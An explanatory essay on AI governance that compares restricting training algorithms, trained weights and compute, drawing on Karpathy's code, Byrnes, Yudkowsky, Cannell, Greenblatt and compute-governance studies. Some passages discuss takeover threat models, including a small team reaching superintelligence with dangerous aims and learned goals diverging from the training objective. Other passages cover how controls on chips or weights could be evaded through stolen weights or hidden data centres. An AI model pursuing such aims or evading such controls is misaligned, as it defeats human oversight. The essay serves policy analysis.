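# Controlling the spread of powerful AI: training algorithm or trained weights

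## Algorithm, weights and compute: what each is and what its holder can do

Developers make a modern AI system by running a training algorithm, a procedure consisting of code and know-how that turns data and a great deal of computing into a trained model. The run produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. The algorithm can be very short, while the weights of a leading model can fill about a terabyte and take tens of thousands of specialised chips to produce. Anyone who wants to keep a dangerous AI system from spreading has to decide which to restrict among the algorithm, the weights and the chips. People who work on this question disagree, and much of their disagreement is about what each one is and what somebody could do with a copy of it.

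### From data to weights

The code for a complete training run can fit into 200 lines of Python. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote one such program, *microgpt* (2026), as a teaching example. It trains a tiny language model of the same family as ChatGPT on a list of people's names, then uses the model to make up new names that sound right.

The program assigns a number to each of the 26 letters and to a 27th symbol that marks the start and end of a name. It then creates about 4,200 weights, also called parameters, and sets them to random values, so they hold no useful information yet. The network is a fixed series of simple arithmetic operations. It combines the letters so far with the weights and gives the probability of each of the 27 symbols coming next.

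Training is a loop. The program picks a name, say "emma", and at each position checks what probability the network gave to the letter that really follows. The measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the n predictions in the name:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(correct next symbol)

A network that guesses evenly among 27 symbols has a loss of log 27, about 3.3, and one that is always certain and always right has a loss of zero. The program computes the gradient, which shows whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, and by how much. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After 1,000 rounds it stops, and the resulting numbers are the trained weights.

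Running the model after training is called inference. *microgpt* feeds the start marker into the network, draws a letter at random according to the probabilities the network outputs, feeds that letter back in, and repeats until it draws the end marker. The weights do not change during this process. A chatbot writes its answers with essentially the same loop, using fragments of words instead of single letters.

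All this arithmetic uses compute, which is measured either as the total number of operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications), or as the capacity of the hardware, in FLOP per second. The cheapest version of Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a full pipeline for building a small chatbot, takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips run the whole pipeline in just under four hours, for about $100. A single H100 would produce nearly the same model but take eight times as long. A cap on the size of a training run therefore limits total operations, while a cap on the number of chips limits capacity, which a developer can make up for, up to a point, by training for longer.

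Karpathy says that talking to a model trained for $100 is "a bit like talking to a kindergartener". Training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Once trained, the same model can run on a cluster of only a few GPUs.

### Two things that go by the name of "the algorithm"

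People in this dispute use the word "algorithm" for two quite different things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

Sometimes they mean a short, general learning algorithm that would use compute far more efficiently than today's methods and yield AI at human level or beyond. Nobody has found such an algorithm or shown that one exists. The worry is that if somebody did find one, ordinary computers could run it. Barnett considers a similar idea, a new paradigm that needs dramatically less compute, and calls it speculative. He also places it on a spectrum with the ordinary improvements that researchers make, which seems right, because a method that cut the compute needed by a factor of a hundred would be hard to assign to either category.

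At other times they mean what laboratories already know, which the research organisation RAND calls "algorithmic insights". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for example in efficiency or performance. Some apply to the main training run, such as the transformer (the network design behind current language models) or a better way of cleaning data. Others apply after it, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide a further round of training. Still others make a finished model cheaper to run or improve its answers. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public.

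The hypothetical algorithm would be frightening because it would be both short and efficient. Some existing algorithms are already short. Karpathy describes the 200 lines of his *microgpt* as containing the full algorithmic content of a GPT, and adds: "Everything else is just efficiency." That is a fair description of the core method, but efficiency is most of what matters to anyone deciding what to restrict. Anyone can download *microgpt*, and it poses no danger because a run large enough to produce a powerful model would never finish. One commenter on Karpathy's page reported making the same tiny computation about 250 times faster by rewriting it with a standard numerical library and working out the gradients by hand.

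### How large the code and the weights are

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a file of 10^12 bytes, or 1 TB. Barnett gives roughly the same size for the top open models.

For the other side of the comparison, take *train_gpt2.c*, a public program that trains GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. It is a single file of 1,175 lines and 49.5 KB. At 3,000 characters to the page it would print out on about 17 pages. Divide 10^12 by 49,500 and the weights come out about 20 million times larger than the code. Other choices of program move the figure without changing the picture:

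| Program | What it does | Size of code | A 1 TB weight file is larger by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| *microgpt* | trains and runs a toy model | 8 KB | 120 million |
| *train_gpt2.c* | trains GPT-2 | 49.5 KB | 20 million |
| *nanochat* | whole pipeline for a small chatbot | 334 KB | 3 million |

This gap results from scale. The 4,200 weights in *microgpt*, at four bytes each, take up 17 KB, only about twice as much as the program that trains them. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights, which take up about 500 MB at the same precision, some 10,000 times the size of *train_gpt2.c*. Larger models have more weights but don't necessarily need more code. In *nanochat*, the main change needed to train a bigger model is raising the setting for the number of layers. *Introducing gigaGPT* (2023), from the chip maker Cerebras, claims that 565 lines are enough to train models of well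 over 100 billion weights on the company's own large-memory hardware. This is a vendor's claim about the size of model the code can handle, and it is not evidence that the code would produce a good one.

Code that laboratories rely on can be much longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention custom training pipelines of tens of thousands of lines. At *nanochat*'s average of about 40 characters per line, a 50,000-line pipeline would come to 2 MB. The weights would still be half a million times larger, but 2 MB is too much for anyone to memorise. The same RAND report also describes insights that a person could pass on in a few sentences of conversation. So only some of what laboratories know is short enough to memorise. Some of the know-how isn't in any file and is known only to the engineers who have made the system work.

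### What a copy gives its holder

Someone who obtains the weights of a frontier model can use it immediately if they have suitable chips and software. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, they can run the model, adapt it and extract value from it with no further research. By Barnett's figures, the number of chips needed is small.

Adapting a model also takes little compute. Fine-tuning is ordinary training that starts from existing weights instead of random ones. With Karpathy's nanoGPT (2022), an earlier teaching program, training the smallest GPT-2 from scratch takes about four days on eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip, while fine-tuning an existing GPT-2 on a small collection of Shakespeare can take a few minutes on one chip. Anyone who copies the weights benefits from the compute used in the original run without paying for it. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose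 weights anyone may download, deliberately gives everyone that benefit.

An algorithmic insight can improve every model its holder trains from then on, but it doesn't give them a model to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A thief who obtained the core techniques before their publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have made any large language model of their own much more usable and kept that advantage in each later generation. The RAND report therefore rates certain insights as, in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model.

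An actor can carry out a stolen training recipe only with enough compute, data and engineering talent. A thief without these can still sell the recipe to someone better equipped or use it to close a particular gap, but its value depends far more on who holds it than the value of a weight file does. A short general algorithm, if one existed, would matter because it would require little compute, and perhaps little data and engineering too, so more actors could use it.

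The contrast between using and building weakens when a model can automate AI research. Barnett points out that such a model could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. Someone who stole its weights could use its existing capabilities and also run it to help develop the next algorithm.

The two kinds of asset also overlap, because weights reveal part of how they were produced. *microgpt*, for example, keeps its weights as a set of labelled tables. Anyone who opened them could read off the number of layers, the width of the network and the general arrangement of its parts. They would not find the size of the training steps, the number of rounds or the list of names it was trained on, although they could guess at the names by running the model and looking at its output. Likewise, someone who copied a frontier model's weights would learn much of its design but less of its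 training recipe. This is one reason why RAND's scheme for protecting insights starts from adequate protection of the weights and adds further measures.

### Two senses of "safety-relevant"

Arguments about whether the algorithm or the weights are "what matters for safety" often confuse two questions. One is what would make harm possible if it were copied. The other is what determines how the system behaves, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or pursues aims its developers never intended.

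A model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. A model trained on the works of Shakespeare with Karpathy's nanoGPT code produces mock Shakespeare, while one trained on another text with the same code imitates that text, so an inspector could not tell from the code alone which model they were dealing with. The algorithm also matters, since a method such as reinforcement learning from human feedback exists largely to change how a model behaves, but it does so by changing the weights. An engineer who wants to know whether a particular system is safe to deploy therefore has good reason to study its weights.

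People can agree completely about where a system's behaviour comes from and still disagree about what to keep from spreading, because the dispute about restriction is about copying. A training algorithm could leave the resulting system's behaviour almost entirely open and still be the most dangerous thing to publish, if it let thousands of people build powerful systems of whatever character they liked. A weight file might be the most important thing to guard for the next few years, even if all the key ideas behind it were public.

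One side holds that the training algorithm must be kept from spreading, because computers able to run a good enough algorithm are everywhere, or soon will be. Anyone who learned it could produce their own weights, so guarding one particular file would achieve little. The other side holds that weights and compute are the practical bottleneck and the only things anyone can count, guard or withhold. Barnett analyses a regime based on controlling compute. States would prohibit training runs above a set number of operations and gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also limit research to keep better algorithms from making the threshold less effective.

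## The argument that a short algorithm is the thing to restrict

The case for restricting the algorithm is about a discovery that nobody has made yet. It has five steps:

1. A short general algorithm exists, and somebody could find it.
2. It needs little compute, for training a system from scratch as well as for running one.
3. Computers of that capacity are already so widespread that nobody could withdraw them.
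4. Nobody can recall an algorithm after its publication.
5. Therefore governments and laboratories have to keep the algorithm from spreading.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends the first four steps at length. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns and what a machine built on the same principles would be like. He doesn't endorse the fifth, because he thinks it is hopeless in practice. The argument depends most on the claim about compute, which has the least evidence.

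### Is there such an algorithm to find?

Byrnes thinks that today's language models are the wrong kind of algorithm. He believes they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that developers make up for this with huge amounts of compute and engineering. He expects somebody to find it, "probably" in 5 to 25 years, though he adds that nobody knows.

His existence proof is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. On his account it is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, with about 100 million repeating units of six or so layers each. Nobody knows how it works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and computers, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. A person given the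 controls of an unfamiliar robot will improve within hours, without anybody redesigning their brain.

This proves that a general learner is physically possible. It is weaker evidence that the method is simple, because an organ can look uniform and still depend on much fine detail.

One objection is that if a much better method existed, the companies spending billions on AI would have found it. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies seldom come from a sudden breakthrough that could have happened years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and points out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a $1 million prize. These examples show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but not that there is an undiscovered one in AI.

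### What the size of the genome shows

For readers who doubt his account of the cortex, Byrnes has a fallback: whatever the brain's algorithm is, it has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so:

3.1 × 10^9 × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10^9 bits ≈ 775 MB

The 775 MB is an upper limit on the design that people inherit through their DNA. The part that describes how the brain learns must be smaller, since the DNA also has to cover the liver, the immune system and everything else. One commenter on Byrnes's post puts the brain's share at 1 MB but doesn't explain the estimate.

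By the estimate Byrnes uses, the brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. The genome's limit of 6.2 × 10^9 bits works out to 0.00006 of a bit per synapse, so the genome can't list how strong each one should be. It can only contain rules for growing and adjusting synapses, and their strengths must depend in large part on experience. In machine-learning terms, people inherit something closer to a training algorithm than to a set of weights.

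Nobody knows how short that algorithm is. A 775 MB file is nearly 16,000 times the size of *train_gpt2.c*, the GPT-2 training program, and would fill about 258,000 printed pages. Even 1 MB would fill over 300. Any file in this range fits on a memory stick but is too long to memorize. DNA is also not a self-contained program, because a living cell has to read it. Some of what makes a brain work may come from the machinery of the cell and the growing body.

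We also can't infer from the genome's size how much compute the algorithm would need or how hard it would be to find. A short program can take any length of time to run, which is why *microgpt* is harmless. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the algorithm, but a person who received the finished design would skip that search, which is the best reason to worry about publication in particular.

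One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* says the genome has ample room for, say, 20 separate hard-to-discover innovations. Evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, so a brain with only some of the 20 should work to some degree. If that is right, researchers will build weak versions first, and everyone will have some warning. Byrnes answers that a partial version would do nothing that language models can't already do, so few people would notice it until it was nearly complete. Another commenter supports Byrnes with an analogy to the steam engine. Engineers developed the modern engine through a series of cruder ones, but someone who copies a finished engine one part at a time may not have a working engine until the last part is in place.

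### Architecture or accumulated content

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were already arguing in blog posts about whether a few ideas could ever matter this much. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts. Yudkowsky expects that a small project could produce an AI that rapidly outgrows everyone else.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to build better tools, and repeat until it can take over the world. He thought the nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be used in this way. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought a few more key insights would not have saved the team, because most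 tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had improved only the outermost layer of the work. A better way to copy and paste saves some typing but doesn't improve the brain processes that produce good sentences. He argued that people underestimate those processes because they can't observe them in themselves. His evidence was that a long line of AI projects, in which programmers entered facts by hand, had produced research papers but no intelligence. He wrote that without the underlying algorithms, such a system was only "a tape recorder playing back human words".

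Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagree about what separates people from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to a fairly small change in brain circuitry. A human brain is only about three times larger than expected for a primate of our size, and it does not seem to need a thousand times as many genes. Hanson, according to Kaj Sotala's summary in the same book, thinks people gained a way to save and accumulate knowledge that used to be lost whenever somebody died.

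Language models have since supported part of each man's view. Systems that learn for themselves did beat systems built from facts entered by hand, and the learning program can be tiny. But it learns so much because billions of people had already written down what they knew, and it got this good through years of small improvements by a large industry. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Byrnes in the comments, considers the huge investment in AI modest evidence against the small-group picture, favouring the gradual view by about two to one, because Yudkowsky had not expected large economic effects so early.

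Byrnes accepts that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, but he denies that a brain-like system would have to. Children who grow up without exposure to a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with their sign language, whereas a language model trained on no language would never produce any. Greenblatt doubts that this makes much difference in practice. He expects developers to combine any new method with imitation of human data, because that would bring useful results sooner.

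The choice of what to restrict depends on where an AI system's ability comes from. If it comes mostly from accumulated content, a stolen algorithm still needs long training to be useful, and it is better to guard the trained system, where the content is stored. If it comes mostly from the architecture, training is quick and anyone who has the algorithm can do it, so the algorithm is the thing to restrict.

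### Today's methods may already be the core

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, agrees that the algorithm of intelligence is simple and thinks researchers already have it. Its core is approximate Bayesian inference, which roughly means revising beliefs in proportion to the evidence. He argues that evolution found it several times and that the pioneers of neural networks worked out much of it in the 1990s. In his view, researchers then needed only enough compute, and from that point on the amount of intelligence depends on the amount of training.

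Cannell sees the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. It is three times larger and spends three times longer in childhood, which with some fine-tuning comes to about ten times the training compute. He takes the threefold difference in size as evidence that scale matters, while Yudkowsky took the same difference as evidence of how much a small change in design can achieve.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* lists several alternatives to the transformer that match but don't clearly beat it, and concludes that most of the gains come from scale. Another commenter replies that these designs might all share a limit that a very different approach would not have. The designs' similar performance is consistent with both views.

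The evidence from neuroscience is also inconclusive. A commenter on an earlier post by Byrnes cites experiments in which the internal activity of language models resembles activity in the brain's language areas, and infers that the two compute much the same thing. Byrnes replies with a thought experiment in which the visual cortex uses one kind of network but scientists know only about a cruder kind. They would find many similarities between the cruder network and the brain, and wrongly conclude that the two were the same.

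Greenblatt objects on practical grounds that, although a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, getting from that core to today's systems took many years of research and development. If the next paradigm is like this one, anyone who obtained a leaked core idea would still need to do much more work to build a working system.

If Cannell is right, the algorithm is short, but it is too late to restrict it because it is already in textbooks and in Karpathy's 200 lines of code. That would leave only compute and weights to restrict.

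### How much compute it would take to run

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single 2023 gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI at human level and human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could do so at a fifth of human speed or better. By human level he meant the ability to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He also assumed that people would have had about three years to make the method efficient.

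Byrnes treats the brain as an upper limit in this calculation. Assuming 10^14 synapses, each passing on a signal once every one to ten seconds, and counting one operation per signal, Byrnes gets at most 10^14 FLOP per second. An RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second.

The figure of one operation per signal is Byrnes's own judgement. Joe Carlsmith's report on brain computation, which Byrnes started from, allowed up to 100, and its upper figure for signals was also ten times higher. Byrnes defends his low figure by arguing that doing the same job as a device can take much less compute than imitating it exactly. For example, an enthusiast struggled to reproduce a 1990 Super Nintendo perfectly on a PC that ran 1,000 times faster than the console, while rougher emulators had played the same games well enough on PCs of the 1990s. Byrnes thinks that a program that used the brain's methods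 directly would similarly need perhaps 100 times less compute than a simulation of its neurons, though he says he offers no justification for the factor of 100.

Memory could also be a bottleneck. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores about 10 GB of information or less, which the card could read through 100 times a second. In June 2024 he published two corrections. He raised his limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who is supposed to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also acknowledged that he had confused the information a brain holds with the capacity it needs, because a learner may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of many unlikely hypotheses in case one turns out to be true.

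He left his percentages unchanged. That seems a little generous, because at the new limit the stored knowledge would no longer fit in an RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory.

| Estimate | Capacity needed to run a human-level AI | Number of RTX 4090 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | a 1995 home computer, or even less | far below 1 |
| Byrnes | up to 10^14 FLOP per second | about 1 |
| Carlsmith | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second | 0.1 to 1,200 |
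| Metaculus forecasters, median of 108 | 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second | about 3,600 |

Yudkowsky's estimates are the most extreme. He has suggested that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could fit a human-level mind onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He has also suggested that human engineers might fit one onto a home computer from 1995 if they had a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes found no written justification for either claim. He doubts the first because a 286 can address only 16 MB of memory and may be too slow even to process live video.

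Yudkowsky bases his figures on a belief that the brain wastes energy. He has estimated that it uses about half a million times the thermodynamic limit, the least energy that physics allows for a computation. Cannell argues that Yudkowsky misunderstands what a synapse does. He says it performs something like an analogue multiplication, which needs far more energy than flipping a switch, and that sending signals over long distances takes energy too. In his view, brains are close to the best that conventional hardware could achieve.

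If Cannell is right about this, running a human-level mind on a 286 looks hopeless. Byrnes's estimate is hardly affected, because it doesn't require a machine to be more efficient than the brain. Energy is not much of an obstacle either. Byrnes points out that a chip using 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts would cost about $2 an hour in electricity. A commenter on Cannell's post notes that someone who couldn't make a brain more efficient could still build one the size of a factory.

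The more serious problem for Byrnes is that graphics cards and brains are good at different things. Each brain cell is linked to only a few of the others, while a graphics card reaches its top speed only on dense blocks of numbers. A commenter on the 2023 post argues that the card would also have to fetch each connection from memory every time it was needed, which would take about 100 times the memory speed of an RTX 4090, and so about 100 cards. Cannell has argued that training would take about 1,000 GPUs, also because of memory. Byrnes lowered his percentages slightly after Cannell read his draft.

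Even so, 1,000 cards is far fewer than the 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs that Barnett gives for training a frontier model, and many companies and universities could get 1,000. If running the system took 1,000 times more compute than the premise assumes, there would still be far more potential users than anyone could easily supervise.

### Running is not training

A reader of the 2023 post objected that, if governments restrict training runs, the important question is whether someone could train such a system with modest resources, not whether they could run it. Byrnes replied "Hmm, maybe". He added that a system that could run on modest resources would still be dangerous if its code and weights leaked quickly and others could then change its motivations.

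That may well be true, but it undermines the case for restricting the algorithm. If training is expensive and running the trained model is cheap, the weights are the scarce thing, and someone worried about misuse should guard them.

So the argument also depends on training taking little compute. In Byrnes's rough comparison, raising a newborn to be a competent engineer of 20 takes about 20 times the compute the engineer's brain uses in one year of work. For AI, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had put the same ratio at several hundred million, apparently by extrapolating from language models. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference.

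Using the brain's ratio, twenty years of training at 10^14 FLOP per second takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A single RTX 4090, which can roughly match the brain's computing speed, would need about 24 years, roughly as long as a brain takes to learn.

In *Foom & Doom 1* Byrnes goes further. He expects training from scratch to use 1,000 times less compute than the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so this means about 2 × 10^22. He thinks one gaming card might complete a training run in "many months", and that researchers with ten H100s would need a couple of weeks. But 2 × 10^22 FLOP would take the gaming card more than seven years. To finish within one year, the system would have to learn with about a twentieth of the compute in the 20-year upbringing. That is possible on his account, since he calls 10^14 FLOP per second a very conservative limit, but he doesn't do the calculation.

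Cannell estimates that 30 years of human learning takes 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. His lower figure is close to what Byrnes's own numbers imply. Cannell thinks the brain's real advantage is that it needs less data. People think at about ten words or word fragments a second, or about 10 billion in a lifetime, and GPT-3 trained on about 50 times as much. A developer can spend the same compute on a huge network trained on little data or on a network 100 times smaller trained on far more. If he is right, copying the brain would let a developer use less text without saving much compute.

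The chips needed for a lifetime of learning depend heavily on where in Cannell's range the truth lies. At about the speed *nanochat* gets from an H100:

| Training compute | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|
| 6 × 10^22 FLOP (20 years at Byrnes's limit) | about 20 |
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP | about 100 |
| 10^25 FLOP (Cannell's upper figure) | about 3,300 |

One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost roughly $200,000 in 2025, and expected that to fall to about $30,000 in five years. At the 2025 price, Cannell's upper figure would cost about $7 million. A very large number of organisations could therefore afford to train a model with any algorithm that learned as efficiently as a brain, even if a gaming PC were not enough. But an inspector could find a cluster of 3,300 H100s, though not a room with 20. These figures also assume that the algorithm runs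 efficiently on the chips, which the comments about memory give reason to doubt.

Greenblatt has a different reason for doubting that small machines would come first. He expects early versions of any new method to be perhaps 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, to work only on very large clusters, and to take time to improve. He guesses from AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, that going from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times more compute. He thinks somebody would have used a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

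He puts the chance of the extreme case at about 3%. In that case, a small team with less than the equivalent of 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He gives a higher chance, perhaps 10%, to a sudden jump worth two years of ordinary progress happening before AI can fully automate AI research.

Byrnes answers in the 2023 post that far more people experiment on small clusters than on large ones. A university group that found a much better method might develop it to human level on the machines it already had. That could happen, but so far capability has grown with scale, and a group with a promising result would have good reason to look for more chips. The steady fall in the compute needed for a given result is separate evidence, and Byrnes thinks this fall owes a lot to peculiarities of language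 models.

### Withdrawing the chips or recalling the algorithm

The argument assumes that suitable computers are already too common to control, which depends on how much compute the algorithm needs. If a gaming card is enough, the assumption holds. Nvidia had reportedly sold 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly to private individuals, and Byrnes thinks only something like totalitarian surveillance could control such machines. He also considers ten H100s almost impossible to track. If the algorithm needs thousands of data-centre chips, the assumption is false, at least until chips get cheaper.

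Byrnes rejects the argument, made by some people, that small users wouldn't matter because a large data centre running the same algorithm would always be smarter than a gaming PC. He argues that starting a pandemic takes a certain level of ability, and doesn't get harder when someone else has more. The large actors would have to use their advantage to protect everyone, but he notes that governments have not managed to stop dangerous research on viruses.

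Nobody can recall a published algorithm, but the same is true of published weights. People can rediscover an algorithm independently, whereas without a weight file they would have to train another one. Suppressing a paper on brain-like learning would still leave the brain itself available for study, along with what Byrnes estimates are 100,000 papers on how it works in detail. He expects those papers to become much more useful once somebody understands the general outline.

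A published algorithm might also not be enough to build powerful AI. If it needs Hanson's thousands of small insights to work well, readers of the paper would get the idea without the know-how. Byrnes expects very little extra know-how to be needed. He estimates that it would take zero to 30 person-years of further work to get from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence.

### From the premises to a restriction

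Byrnes sees little hope for most AI governance if the first four steps are right. Tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence, and knowing where all the large data centres are and what code they run would help governments only marginally. He also worries about campaigns against large language models, because researchers who want to replace those models with something more powerful can present themselves as allies. He says many already describe their work as "controllable" or "robust".

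He recommends starting technical work now on making such systems safe, rather than secrecy or a ban. He thinks excellent secrecy, combined with a long lead for one careful group, could slow the final stage, but by months at best. He considers regulation of people who experiment with toy models and post their results online so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time.

His own account contains two further reasons why the fifth step doesn't follow from the other four. He expects the crucial method to look irrelevant until about two years before superintelligence, or less. Before then, a censor would have to pick it out from thousands of harmless papers on toy models, when most experts saw nothing special in it. If the censor waited until the method was recognisable, there would be almost no time left to act.

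The other reason is that restricting the algorithm's spread doesn't stop the first group to find it from using it. If Byrnes is right about the speed of the last stage, that group could build a superintelligence before anyone else learned the method, and he expects it to have dangerous aims unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough in safety. Keeping the algorithm from spreading helps only if the first group is more careful than later groups would be, or is willing to stop.

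The argument is strongest as a warning for a cautious group that has found an efficient general method and is deciding whether to publish it. The case for secrecy is very good in that situation, and it would hold even if training took a few million dollars instead of a gaming PC.

### Where the behaviour of such a system would be fixed

Some researchers have hoped that a short algorithm would at least be easier to make safe, because people could read all of it. The 2025 essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* argues that this probably wouldn't work. It holds that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it "looks like noise". The essay cites a proof by the AI researcher Shane Legg that a program able to learn to predict complicated sequences must itself be about as complicated as they are, so a simple learner would have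 to become complicated before it could predict them.

A comment on the essay adds that source code that directly contained every fact about the world, even that tyres are usually black, would be enormous and unreadable. Short code therefore has to be a learning algorithm, and reading it doesn't show what the trained system knows, as with nanoGPT.

The system's goals are partly a separate matter. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores outcomes, for example by giving a point for each game won, and the learning rule adjusts the system to score higher. The reward function can be a few lines of code. Someone who chose it well would have at least some influence over all the system's later behaviour, so the essay treats safety as a matter of choosing what the algorithm optimises. It also warns that this choice may not be enough. A network can acquire goals of its own while it learns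 to score well. For example, a language model's first stage of training rewards only predicting the next piece of text, but this doesn't fully describe what the trained model is trying to do.

Byrnes expects powerful systems to keep learning while in use. In the exchange about training, he says he expects this to include the part of the system related to its goals. Tests on the day of release would then be a poor guide to how the system behaves a year later.

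Someone who receives a weight file at least starts from behaviour that somebody has trained and tested, even if fine-tuning can change it. A short general algorithm would leave every recipient to choose the reward function and the training environment. Even if the discoverers published it with the safest reward function they knew, anyone who downloaded the code could replace those few lines before the first run.

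## The argument that weights and compute are the practical bottleneck

The opposing argument starts from current methods, most of which are public and all of which need enormous amounts of compute to produce a leading model. Capable engineers live in every country. On this view, most groups that trail the leading laboratories do so because they can't or won't spend enough on chips, not because they are missing an idea. A government that wants to limit who has powerful AI should therefore control chips and make sure that developers guard their weights, since anyone who copies the weights can skip the training run.

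### Why most developers are behind

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gave the first full statement of the case for governing AI through compute. Some of its evidence is historical. OpenAI described the design of its language model GPT-3 in a 2020 paper, but the first groups to reproduce the model either had a lot of compute or had large grants from groups that did. Even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets have had to wait months or years for big orders of chips.

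The growth of training runs also suggests that compute is a bottleneck. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The number of operations a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, a factor of 40 to 90 over the same period. Developers achieved most of the remaining growth by spending far more on far larger clusters.

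This shows that compute was necessary, but not that it was enough, because the groups that could afford to reproduce GPT-3 could also afford good engineers. Laboratories have also become more secretive since then. OpenAI published much more about GPT-2 than about GPT-4, and Sastry and colleagues expected the leading developers to continue disclosing less about their algorithms. Know-how may therefore be scarcer now than when people were copying GPT-3.

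People who make this argument must also accept that if only a lack of chips holds most groups back, little will stop them once chips are cheap.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Sastry and colleagues compare the inputs to AI and the resulting models by whether outsiders can detect them, whether their owners can exclude others from using them, whether anyone can measure them, and how few suppliers they come from.

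| Property | Compute | Algorithms | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | high | low | low |
| Excludability | high | low | medium |
| Quantifiability | high | medium | low |
| Concentration of supply | high | medium | high |

Excluding cooling, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, roughly as much as 20,000 American homes. It needs a large building, planning permission and a power connection. Only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

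The owner of a chip can keep other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and two users can't use the same capacity at the same time. Chips also have known speeds, so an inspector who counts them can estimate how much training they could do. A published paper is harder to control because each reader can pass it on for free. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the encryption algorithm RSA.

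Very few companies supply advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia designs more than 90% of the GPUs in data centres. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 advanced AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A government could therefore control them without restricting phones, laptops or most office servers.

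The ratings in the table, which are the authors' judgements, support controlling chips much more than controlling weights. Trained models rate higher than algorithms on excludability, because a developer can keep a weight file on its own servers, and on concentration, because few organisations can produce a leading model. But a copy that gets out is about as hard to detect as an idea. Weights belong in this argument because losing them undoes the control of compute.

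Controlling AI through chips also has limits. A satellite can find a data centre but can't see what the computers inside are doing, and most large data centres do other work besides AI. Someone could also build one underground, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

### How a limit on training would work

The regime that Barnett analyses follows a draft treaty he helped to write. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability, possibly for decades. The authors all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Barnett argues that governments would need largely the same machinery if they only wanted to slow AI development or attach safety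 conditions to it.

States would begin by banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Some existing models are over the limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep running existing models, which Barnett assumes are not catastrophically dangerous. States would have to revisit that assumption as models improved.

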